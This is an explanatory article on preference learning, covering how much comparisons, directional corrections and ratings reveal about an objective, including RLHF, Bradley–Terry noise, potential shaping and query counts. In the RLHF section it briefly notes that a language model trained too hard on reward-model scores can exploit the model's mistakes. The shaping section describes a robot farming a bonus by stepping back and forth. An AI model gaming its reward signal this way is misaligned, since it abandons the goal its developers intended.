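# How Much Coarse, Ordinal or Direction-Only Feedback Can Pin Down an Objective

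## Objectives, and the ways a person can give feedback on them

Preference learning is the study of how to work out what a person wants from the judgements they can give. Economists, psychologists, statisticians and robotics researchers have all worked on it, and it is now a routine part of training AI systems. It starts from the problem that people can usually recognise a good result but cannot put a number on how good it is. For example, a reader can tell which of two summaries is clearer without having a scale of clarity. A passenger can tell that the driver brakes too late, but would struggle to say how much comfort a metre of braking distance is worth.

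OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a simulated robot learning to do a backflip. Almost anyone can judge a backflip, but nobody knows offhand what coefficients a formula for one should have. The team's formula multiplied a measure of backward roll by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the robot's height, and two smaller terms with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.05.

Showing the right behaviour is often no easier than scoring it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, point out that people struggle both to demonstrate how a complicated robot arm should move and to say how much numerical reward a movement deserves. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, assume a user who may be unable to write down the objective or demonstrate the ideal motion, but who can tell whether a given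 motion is the desired one. Lambert similarly observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. We need to work out how much these limited judgements reveal about an objective, and how many of them are needed to identify it.

### What an objective is

An objective is a function that gives every possible outcome a value, with higher values for outcomes the person thinks are better. Philosophers and economists call it a utility function, and machine learning researchers call it a reward function. Robotics engineers often use a cost function, which is the same function with the sign reversed. An objective is a model of the person's judgements, and the person need not be aware of having one. The model fits only if the person can rank any two outcomes and, when they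 prefer A to B and B to C, also prefers A to C. Real people's judgements do not always meet these conditions. Most methods for recovering an objective assume that one exists, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a true reward function may not exist where the judgements are a matter of taste and possibly inconsistent.

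They usually assume something about its form as well. Features are measurable properties of an outcome, and weights are the numbers that fix how much each feature counts. In the linear case the objective is the weighted sum of the features:

value = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

For a self-driving car, the features might be speed, smoothness and distance from other vehicles. If engineers choose the features in advance, learning the objective means learning the weights. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) sets the problem up this way for robots, with a lower and an upper limit on each weight.

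The same form appears in language models, where nobody chooses the features by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a model of human preferences that uses the network's internal representation of a text as its features and puts a weight on each. For LLaMA 7B, that means 4,096 features, none of which has a name. In practice, developers usually train the whole network along with the weights, so the features also change during learning.

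The values in an objective can be ordinal, giving only the order of the outcomes, or cardinal, also giving the size of the differences between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three rising numbers for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff fit that order, whether 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 100, so the order doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. On a cardinal scale, Bangkok might lie three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The values could then be 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because the starting point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Some decisions, including those involving risk, depend on the size of the differences as well as the order.

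### Five kinds of feedback

People can express a judgement about an outcome in several ways, and the ways differ in how much they ask of the person.

| Kind of feedback | What the person supplies | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Directional correction | Which way to change an outcome, but not how far | "Left a bit", to someone hanging a picture |
| Comparison | Which of two outcomes is better | Choosing between two lenses at the optician's |
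| Approval | Whether an outcome is good enough, yes or no | Nodding at a haircut in the mirror |
| Stop signal | A halt to a process while it is running | "That's enough", to someone pouring milk |
| Rating | A number for a single outcome | Giving a hotel four stars out of five |

All five are used with machines. In Jin and colleagues' work, a directional correction can be as simple as "go left" or "go right". It specifies no distance and only has to point towards some improvement. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect approvals.

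All of these can take the same mathematical form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with the person's objective. A comparison is an explicit choice between two options. A stop signal is an implicit choice, because someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. The robot can therefore infer that the person considered stopping there better than continuing as planned. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also applies the scheme to ratings and corrections, treating a rating as a choice of one number from a range and a correction as a choice of one change from those possible.

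The weak point is the unstated options. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system has to guess at them, and that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the objective. If the person pouring the milk stops because the phone rang, "stopping was better than continuing" is still true, but it has little to do with how much milk anyone wanted.

### A running example: the report-writing assistant

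Suppose that an assistant writes reports for a manager, who cares about accuracy, brevity and tone. The assistant can measure each of these in units, and the manager's objective is a weighted sum:

value = accuracy + t1 × brevity + t2 × tone

Accuracy has weight 1. The weights for brevity, t1, and tone, t2, are unknown but lie between 0 and 1, so a unit of either is worth at most a unit of accuracy. Fixing the weight of accuracy loses no information that a comparison could provide, because the manager's preferences depend only on the ratios between the weights. If all three weights doubled, every report would double in value and the manager would still prefer the same ones.

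The candidate set contains every objective consistent with the answers so far. Before the manager has answered anything, it contains every possible pair of values for t1 and t2. Plotted with t1 on the horizontal axis and t2 on the vertical axis, these pairs fill a square with sides of length 1.

Now the assistant shows the manager two reports that are identical except that one is a unit briefer and the other is a unit better in tone. The extra brevity adds t1 to the first report's value, and the better tone adds t2 to the second's. If the manager prefers the briefer report, t1 must be greater than t2, which rules out every candidate above the square's diagonal. This leaves the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which is half the square. If the manager prefers the report with the better tone, the other half remains instead.

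When an answer removes part of the candidate set, that removal is called a cut. A preference for one report over another means that the difference in accuracy, plus t1 times the difference in brevity, plus t2 times the difference in tone, is greater than zero. Each answer adds one such inequality, and the candidate set contains the weights that satisfy them all. With more than two unknown weights, the dividing line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but the reasoning is the same. If tone did not matter, the square would shrink to a line segment from 0 to 1, and each answer would keep the part on one side of some point. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) uses this one-dimensional case to illustrate the "version space", the technical term for the candidate set.

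Other kinds of feedback also rule out parts of the square. Suppose the assistant can shorten a report by one unit only by dropping detail worth 0.4 units of accuracy. If the manager knows this and still answers "shorter", then t1 is greater than 0.4. If shortening the report lost no accuracy, the correction would reveal only that brevity is worth something. An exact rating on the same scale as the objective would narrow the candidates further, to a single line across the square, but somebody who cannot put a number on quality would find it hard to give one.

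Ranking two reports narrows down the manager's weights largely because the objective is a weighted sum. The ranking doesn't show how much better one report is, but the assistant knows how many units of brevity and tone separate them, so the ranking limits the rate at which the manager would trade one for the other. If the assistant takes even one mistaken answer at face value, it discards the part of the square that contains the manager's true weights.

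### Counting and choosing the questions

Query complexity is the number of answers needed to reach a stated accuracy, such as knowing both weights to within 0.05. It depends heavily on which questions are asked. For example, because t1 is at most 1, we already know whether the manager would rather have two more units of accuracy or one more of brevity, so asking would not rule out any more weights.

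*Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) calls questions adaptive if the choice of each one can depend on the answers before it. Suppose the assistant's second question sets one unit of brevity against some amount of accuracy. Half a unit of accuracy would have divided the original square evenly, at t1 = 0.5, but the first answer removed more of the left side than of the right. Three quarters of the remaining triangle lies where t1 is above 0.5, so if the manager prefers the briefer report, the answer removes only a quarter of what was left. An even split now needs about 0.71 units of accuracy. A questionnaire fixed in advance could not be adjusted this way, whereas well-chosen adaptive questions can remove a sizeable fraction of the candidate set each time.

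### Learning the objective and finding the best outcome

Learning the objective (here, finding t1 and t2) is easily confused with finding the best outcome (here, the report that the manager would like most). Finding the best outcome can take far fewer answers.

Suppose that the assistant has three drafts to choose from.

| Draft | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 + 4 t1 + 2 t2 |
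| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 + 2 t1 + 3 t2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 + 4 t1 + 3 t2 |

Draft A is better than B by 2 t1 − t2, and better than C by 1 − t2. Both amounts are positive everywhere in the triangle where t1 is greater than t2. The manager's one answer is therefore enough to choose draft A, although half the square remains and t1 could still be almost anything.

Wilde and colleagues argue that a system should be judged on the outcome, since users care about how a robot behaves, not about the weights in its planner. The usual measure of error is based on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. Theirs is the amount by which the cost of the path the robot would choose with the learned weights exceeds the cost of the best path, with both costs calculated using the user's true weights. Quite different weights can lead to the same path, in which case the usual measure shows an error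 and theirs shows none. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for choosing comparison questions, likewise treats finding the best behaviour as a slightly different problem from learning the reward function.

Learning the objective can still help with later decisions. Suppose a fourth draft arrives with accuracy 6, brevity 0 and tone 2. Draft A is better than this one only if t1 is greater than 0.25, and the manager's answer doesn't show whether it is. An assistant that will face new drafts every week needs to know more about the weights than one with a single report to send.

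An objective is identifiable from a given kind of feedback if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, apart from specified differences such as the choice of unit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, however much data there is. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those reward functions lead to the same result for the intended use.

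### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward, which a programmer ordinarily supplies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people could recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, fitted a reward function to the answers, and trained the system to score well on it while collecting more comparisons.

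Liu and colleagues describe three stages of training for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. They then have the model produce several answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained too hard on its scores can learn to exploit its mistakes. In the terms used above, developers learn the objective in the second stage and search for the best outcome under it in the third. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

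Because people disagree and make mistakes, the reward model treats each comparison as noisy evidence of which answer is better. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the answers' values. Equal values give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

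Comparisons so dominate the field that many people use "RLHF" to mean learning from comparisons alone, which Metz and colleagues regard as a very limited way for people to give feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one drawback in a table of data formats, which is that a comparison may hide how strong a preference is. Some developers do ask people how strong their preference is. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, people marked their choice on an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, the developers reduced those marks to a plain choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

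## Deciding how much of the objective has to be recovered

Even an unlimited number of correct answers of one kind can leave part of an objective unknown. Whether that matters depends on what the objective will be used for.

### What a perfect ranking leaves open

Suppose a person can compare any two outcomes without making mistakes. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that some objective fits all of the person's answers if their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that a small enough change to an outcome never reverses a preference. It rules out a manager for whom any gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of brevity. If accuracy and brevity can both vary smoothly, no objective fits that manager's preferences.

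As with the three holidays, any numbers in the same order fit a ranking equally well. A ranking therefore determines the objective only up to an increasing transformation, which is any change to the values that keeps higher ones higher.

This becomes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have values of 0, 1 and 10 under one objective and 0, 9 and 10 under another, so both objectives rank them the same way. The choice is between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average under both objectives, so it is the better choice under the first objective and the worse choice under the second.

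The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure value from such choices. They proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, those preferences fix the objective except for its unit and zero point. To locate the middle outcome, we can vary the odds of the gamble until the person no longer cares whether they get the gamble or the middle outcome. If that happens at a 10% chance of the best outcome, the middle one lies a tenth of the way from the worst to the best. The person still only says which option is better, and the probabilities provide the scale. However, real people often break the axioms when they choose between gambles.

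Magnitudes can also be recovered without lotteries. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013, first published in 1960) derives cardinal values in three situations: when the options are lotteries, when the person's choices are random, and when outcomes are made up of independent factors. The last two matter most for learning from comparisons.

### Matching the data to the use

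Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether a kind of feedback is sufficient for its intended use. They put two objectives in the same group if unlimited data of that kind would be identical under both. The feedback is sufficient if all the objectives in each group would give the same result in the intended use.

Four objectives for the same three outcomes show how this works.

| Values of the worst, middle and best outcomes | Value of an even gamble between worst and best | Better choice |
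|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 5 | Gamble |
| 0, 2, 20 | 10 | Gamble |
| 5, 6, 15 | 10 | Gamble |
| 0, 9, 10 | 5 | Middle outcome |

A perfect ranking cannot distinguish the four objectives. It is enough for picking the best outcome, which is the same under all four, but not for deciding about the gamble. Comparisons of lotteries distinguish the last objective from the other three, which differ only in unit and zero point and always lead to the same decision. Exact ratings would distinguish all four, but neither decision requires that.

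Skalse and colleagues conclude from this framework that processing the data cannot remove an ambiguity, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. They also conclude that combining two kinds of feedback reduces ambiguity if each can distinguish some objectives that the other cannot. However, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and they suggest that collecting data from several environments could help more.

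### Potential shaping

Many objectives apply to sequences of actions rather than single outcomes. A robot collects a reward at each step, and the value of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. In this setting, a reward function can change a good deal without affecting which behaviour is best.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of runs. Other increasing transformations can change it, even though they preserve the ranking of single steps. Without discounting, a run with rewards of 3 and 3 is better than one with rewards of 5 and 0, because it totals 6 rather than 5. If we square the rewards, the totals become 18 and 25, and the second run is better.

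A less obvious change is potential shaping. It assigns a number, called a potential, to each state the robot can be in. At every step, it then adds the discounted potential of the new state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the old one:

new reward = old reward + discount × potential of new state − potential of old state

Suppose a robot earns nothing for reaching a halfway point and 10 for going on to the goal, where the run ends. With a discount of 0.9, the run is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the halfway point has a potential of 5 and the other states have a potential of zero. The first step earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the run is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is still 9. The potentials of later states cancel along any route, so only the starting state's potential can change the total. It changes the total by the same amount for every route from that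 state, so the robot's options there keep their order.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping never changes which policies (rules for what to do in each state) are optimal. They also showed that any change other than shaping and positive scaling can make the robot behave worse in some environment, and they traced several well-known bugs to bonuses that did not come from a potential. If our robot received 4.5 every time it reached the halfway point and lost nothing on leaving, it could collect about 23.7 by stepping back and forth forever, compared with 13.5 for going to the goal.

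In one fixed environment, more changes to the reward are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set, which is every change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state.

### What comparisons of behaviour determine

Skalse and colleagues then work out what unlimited comparisons reveal about a reward function. This depends on whether people compare only complete runs or also fragments of any length, and on whether they make mistakes. In the noisy cases, mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a known number that sets how consistent the person is.

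| Unlimited data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Exact values of complete runs | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and at most any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
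| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | The scale, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and possibly more |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over complete runs | The scale, and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |

In every row, the rewards for steps that never occur in the data are also undetermined. With fragments, these are the steps impossible in the environment, and with complete runs, they are the steps the robot can never reach from a starting state.

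How much of the reward can be recovered from noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments depends on the environment. Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1.9, and the discount is 0.9. Taking the first action twice is worth 1 + 0.9, the same as taking the second once, so the person reports a tie. Only rewards in the ratio 1 to 1.9 produce that tie, so the comparisons determine everything about the reward except its scale. In another environment, the only rewarding step might lead to a state where nothing more can happen, and any positive reward for that step would then produce the same answers.

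Most of these sources are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which can fail if the environment is random. Choosing an action in a random environment means choosing a lottery over runs, and a ranking of the runs doesn't determine which lottery is better.

### Why mistakes carry information

The table contains a surprise, which is that people who make mistakes reveal more than people who don't. The reason is that mistakes are more common when two options are close in value. Let d be the difference in value between two options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P of choosing the better one is

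P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The odds of choosing it, P / (1 − P), are then e^d. Taking logarithms gives

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

The log-odds of the choice are therefore equal to the difference in value.

Suppose a manager picks report X over report Y 75% of the time, and Y over Z 99% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 99 to 1, so the differences in value are ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The second gap is more than four times the first. If the manager never made mistakes, they would choose X over Y and Y over Z every time, and we couldn't tell which gap was larger. We can check the model by offering the manager X against Z. The odds should multiply to 297 to 1, so the manager should choose X about 99.7% of the time.

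Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely by comparing a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. The log-odds of choosing the step over the empty fragment give the step's reward, including its zero point. If we don't know how consistent the person is, we can't recover the reward's scale, because a careful person with small differences in value produces the same choice frequencies as a careless person with large ones.

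Measuring large differences this way takes a lot of data. A 99% preference means a gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference means a gap of 6.9, yet 100 identical choices in a row are quite possible under either. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes how small errors near certainty spread to other comparisons. In its example, people choose option i over k 99% of the time and k over j 2% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model implies that they choose i over j about 67% of the time. That implied figure rises to 99.5% if a trained model learns 99.99% instead of 99%, and falls to 50% if it learns 98.01%.

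### How much rests on the noise model

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that without assumptions about the noise in people's choices, choice frequencies reveal nothing about their preferences, not even which option is better. Suppose Y is better than X by 1 on average, but the person's impression of the difference fluctuates. Three quarters of the time X seems 1 better, and a quarter of the time Y seems 7 better. The person chooses X 75% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model wrongly ranks X above Y.

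Stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions.

| Assumption about the noise | What unlimited choice frequencies reveal |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Symmetric around the true difference | Which of two compared options is better |
| The same distribution for every pair | Also the order of two options that people have compared only with a third |
| The same distribution for every pair, and a rich enough set of options | The objective, up to its unit and zero point |
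| Bradley–Terry with known consistency | The size of every difference |

Choice frequencies can give cardinal values even without assuming an exact logistic curve. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, assumed only that the more often people choose one option over another, the larger the difference in value. They showed that this is enough if the options are finely spaced and the frequencies pass a consistency test. The test requires that whenever people choose a over b at least as often as c over d, they also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. With only three options, the frequencies would show which of the two gaps between adjacent options is larger, but not by how much.

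*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the same idea to language models when the curve linking value to choice is unknown. Differences in value have to add up, so the gap between the first and third answers must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. When there are at least three possible answers and the gaps vary enough, the only increasing transformation that preserves all of these sums is multiplication by a constant. Only the scale and a separate starting point for each prompt remain undetermined, so developers can estimate the curve from the data. Kallus warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the values.

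These results still require the same curve to apply to every pair, which is hard to defend in general. Davidson and Marschak mention someone who always takes six cents over five and thousands of dollars over nothing. The choice frequencies are the same, but nobody thinks the differences in value are equal. Six cents against five is an easy choice because the options differ in only one obvious respect. Two reports with different strengths could be hard to compare even if one is much better, and someone using the model would wrongly infer from the hesitation that the difference is small.

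One response is to let the noise differ between answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average value and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot identify both, since multiplying every average and spread by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. It therefore adds two fixed thresholds and collects data on how often each answer clears them. If an answer clears a threshold of 0 about 84% of the time and a threshold of 1 half the time, its average must be 1 and its spread about 1.

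Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times instead, because people tend to decide faster when the difference between the options seems large. In the example where the person usually picks the worse option, the occasional choices of Y would be unusually quick, which is a sign that the noise is lopsided. If the choices of Y are not much quicker than those of X, then X is at least as good as Y, whatever the shape of the noise.

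### What a linear form restores

Comparisons that trade independent factors against each other can also reveal magnitudes, even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose two candidates for the manager's weights on accuracy, brevity and tone are (1, 0.6, 0.3) and (1, 0.7, 0.3). To tell them apart, the assistant can offer one more unit of brevity in exchange for 0.65 units of accuracy. The trade is worth −0.05 with the first set of weights and +0.05 with the second, so the manager's answer rules one of them out. A trade like this exists for any two sets of weights unless one is a positive multiple of the other. With enough varied comparisons, perfect answers therefore determine the weights up to scale.

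The comparisons have to vary enough to separate the weights. If every gain of one unit in brevity comes with a loss of one unit in tone, and accuracy never changes, the answers depend only on which of their weights, t1 or t2, is larger. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify the weights only along directions that affect differences in reward.

A related problem arises when some groups of options are never compared with each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley–Terry values for a fixed set of items are identifiable, apart from a constant added to all of them, if the comparisons form a strongly connected network, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If people compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays, no chain links the two groups, and the data cannot show whether the best poem is better than the worst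 essay.

The linear form is also an assumption, and comparisons of finished reports can only partly test it. Suppose three reports have weighted sums of 2, 7 and 10. If the weighted sum is the manager's true objective, the middle report is better than an even gamble between the other two, which is worth 6. But if the true objective is the square of the weighted sum, the values are 4, 49 and 100, and the gamble is better, at 52. The manager would rank every pair of reports the same way in both cases. The recovered weights are right for trading brevity against accuracy, but we can't infer from them how the manager feels about risk.

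Debreu's result on independent factors needs a weaker assumption than linearity. If at least three factors matter, and preferences over any of them don't depend on the levels of the rest, the objective is a sum of one function per factor. A complete ranking then fixes that sum up to its unit and zero point. The functions can be curves, so the tenth unit of brevity may be worth less than the first. But the gaps in value that this method recovers describe trade-offs between factors, and applying them to gambles takes a further assumption.

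### Using the objective somewhere new

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose a robot has an action that leads to the left or right room with equal probability, and someone is inferring the robot's rewards from its behavior. The action's average reward is 5 if left is worth 10 and right is worth 0, and also if the two values are swapped, so no amount of watching would distinguish the two cases. In a new building where the action always led left, it would be worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

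Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a reward is learned from data derived from a robot's policy, its value for an action could be almost anything wherever the new environment responds differently to that action. Noisy comparisons of fragments avoid this particular problem because people can compare going left with going right directly. But the comparisons give no information about steps that were impossible in the old environment and are possible in the new one.

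*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the framework to learners that infer a reward function from behaviour using a wrong model of the person. A model is robust to an error if the learned objective always falls in the same group as the true one, where each group contains objectives that are interchangeable for the intended use. The same test applies to comparisons. If a learner overestimates a manager's consistency by a factor of two, it infers differences half as large as the true ones, which is harmless for any use that ignores scale. If the manager is consistent about brevity but erratic about tone, a learner that assumes equal consistency for both distorts the ratio between their weights.

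For the standard models of behaviour, Skalse and Abate find that some errors are tolerable, but slight errors in the discount or in the account of how actions lead to results can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. Both papers assume unlimited data, so they show what is possible in principle, not how many answers it takes.

### Choosing the feedback

In practice, we can start by naming the use, then list the differences between objectives that it tolerates, and only then choose the feedback.

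| Use | Differences it tolerates | Feedback that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished reports | Any increasing transformation | Accurate comparisons |
| Deciding whether any report is worth sending | Any increasing transformation that preserves the cut-off | Accurate comparisons that include "send nothing" as an option |
| Choosing among future reports with the same features | Any increasing transformation of the weighted sum | Accurate and varied comparisons, if the linear form holds |
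| Choosing between plans with uncertain results | Changes of unit and zero point | Comparisons of lotteries, or noisy comparisons with a sound noise model |
| Finding an optimal policy in the same environment | Positive scaling, potential shaping and anything else that keeps the same actions optimal | Noisy comparisons of runs, or comparisons of lotteries over runs |

These are sufficient conditions, and a particular case may need less, since comparisons can find the best option while the weights stay unknown.

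A small change in how the objective is used can change which parts of it have to be recovered. When developers train a language model with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, adding a constant to every reward has no effect, but doubling the rewards halves the penalty's relative weight. Kallus observes that the scale of the rewards stops mattering if the developers instead fix how far the model may move in total. They then don't need to recover the scale, which comparisons may be unable to reveal.

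## Choosing between directions, comparisons and ratings

When several kinds of feedback would be enough for the intended use, the choice between them depends on how much each answer reveals and how reliably people can give it. To see how much an answer can reveal, suppose first that the person makes no mistakes and the objective is a weighted sum of known features.

### What one answer reveals

A comparison gives one linear inequality on the weights, as in the running example. So does a directional correction, which means that the value starts to rise when the outcome moves in the indicated direction. The value is a weighted sum of the features, so its slope is the same weighted sum of the features' slopes:

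slope of value = (weight 1 × slope of feature 1) + (weight 2 × slope of feature 2) + … > 0

The learner can calculate the features' slopes, so only the weights are unknown. In the running example, "shorter" gives the inequality t1 > 0.4. Jin and colleagues prove the same result for robots, where a push on the controls at one moment also changes the later motion, so the slopes have to include those effects.

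Directions are also easier to get right than distances. Suppose a report is 12 pages long, the ideal is 8, and being too short is as bad as being too long. Any cut of less than 8 pages improves the report. At 9 pages, only a cut of less than 2 pages helps, but "shorter" is still correct. Jin and colleagues point out that half of all possible directions are valid wherever the robot is. The range of valid distances, however, shrinks as the robot approaches the goal.

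An exact rating gives an equation. Suppose the manager's true weights are t1 = 0.6 for brevity and t2 = 0.3 for tone. The manager rates draft A, worth 5 + 4 t1 + 2 t2, at 8.0, and draft B, worth 5 + 2 t1 + 3 t2, at 7.1. Only the true weights fit both ratings. Comparing the same drafts would show only that 2 t1 is greater than t2.

In general, d independent ratings fix d weights. A report with accuracy 5, brevity 8 and tone 4 would not help the assistant after draft A, because its equation is 8 t1 + 4 t2 = 6, which is draft A's equation doubled. For d ratings to be enough, they also have to be on the objective's own scale. If the manager's scale has an unknown unit and zero point, there are two more unknowns, and the assistant needs four ratings instead of two.

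### Counting the answers

N yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^N ways, so they can lead to at most 2^N different conclusions. This is true even if the questions are adaptive. Suppose we want to confine each of d weights to a fraction e of its range. Each conclusion then covers a fraction e^d of the original candidate set, and we need at least (1/e)^d conclusions to cover all of it. Therefore

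2^N ≥ (1/e)^d, so N ≥ d log2(1/e)

For 10 weights and a fraction of 1/100, there are 100^10 cases to distinguish, which takes at least 67 yes-or-no answers. If each answer has seven levels, N answers have 7^N possible outcomes, and the minimum falls to 24.

| Possible answers to each question | Fewest answers for 10 weights to 1% of their range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 7 | 24 |
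| 100 | 10 |
| Any exact number | 10 |

The advantage of ratings therefore depends on how many levels a person can use reliably. Greater accuracy takes fairly few extra answers in every format. For example, locating the weights ten times as precisely raises the minimum number of yes-or-no answers from 67 to 100.

Comparisons can come close to the minimum if the assistant can offer any trade. It can offer trades between accuracy and one other feature at a time, and each answer can halve the range of possible values for that feature's weight. Seven answers divide the range by 128, so ten weights take 70 answers.

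Anikin, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy sign-based box splitting*, prove the same bound for a search that uses comparisons to find the best outcome. They also show that allowing a procedure to fail up to half of the time saves at most one answer.

These counts are low because the learner knows the features, so it knows where each answer will cut the candidate set. Basu, Kerger and Molinaro (2025), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization*, study a search for a point in an unknown convex region (one without dents or holes). If the learner tries a point outside the region, some plane separates that point from the region, but the learner can't see the plane. It can only choose a direction and ask which way the plane faces relative to that direction. The number of questions then grows at least with the square of d, even if each answer is an exact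 number instead of a yes or no, because every plane has its own unknown tilt with d components to work out.

### What the size of a slope adds

A person could also respond to an outcome by saying whether to turn each adjustable setting up or down. Anikin and colleagues prove that each such answer, which gives one sign per setting, can at best halve the worst-case error in the settings. To see why, suppose that the ideal length of a report is between 0 and 16 pages. Any length the assistant tries splits that range in two, and the ideal could be in the larger part, so at least half of the range can remain after each answer. Seven answers are enough to reduce the error to below 1% of its initial value. With ten settings, those seven answers contain 70 signs, which is consistent with the counting bound.

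If the person could also give the size of each slope, one answer might be enough. Suppose the value falls by half the square of the distance from the ideal length. The slope at 8 pages is then the ideal length minus 8, so a slope of −3 means the ideal is 5 pages. This works only because the learner knows the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes with distance.

Signs can also mislead a learner that infers too much from them. One of Anikin and colleagues' examples has the same mathematics as two radiators heating a room, the first set 0.9 units above its ideal setting and the second 1 unit below. The room is slightly cold, so the person truthfully says to turn both up. If the learner concludes that the first radiator's ideal setting must be higher and discards all the lower ones, it can never find the best combination. The answer gives a correct inequality for the slope at the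 current settings, but not the location of the ideal ones.

### Calibration and drift in ratings

People can use only a limited number of rating levels. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a test in which one of its authors trained a simulated running robot by rating short video clips on scales with two to eight levels. Training worked better with three to seven levels than with two or eight, perhaps because it is hard to give each of eight levels a distinct meaning. The test involved only one person and three runs per scale. The minimum for our ten weights would be 42 ratings with three reliable levels and 24 with seven.

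People also disagree about what the levels mean. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and to compare them in pairs. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the top or bottom score 10% of the time and another 81%, although all could consult reference paintings for each level. Some of this spread may come from the paintings themselves, because each expert judged only one of three categories.

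*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports that three annotators scored the same outputs from eight AI systems and gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. The correlation between any two annotators was only 0.17 or 0.18. Correlation ignores differences in average score, so adjusting for how generous each annotator was would not have made the ratings reliable.

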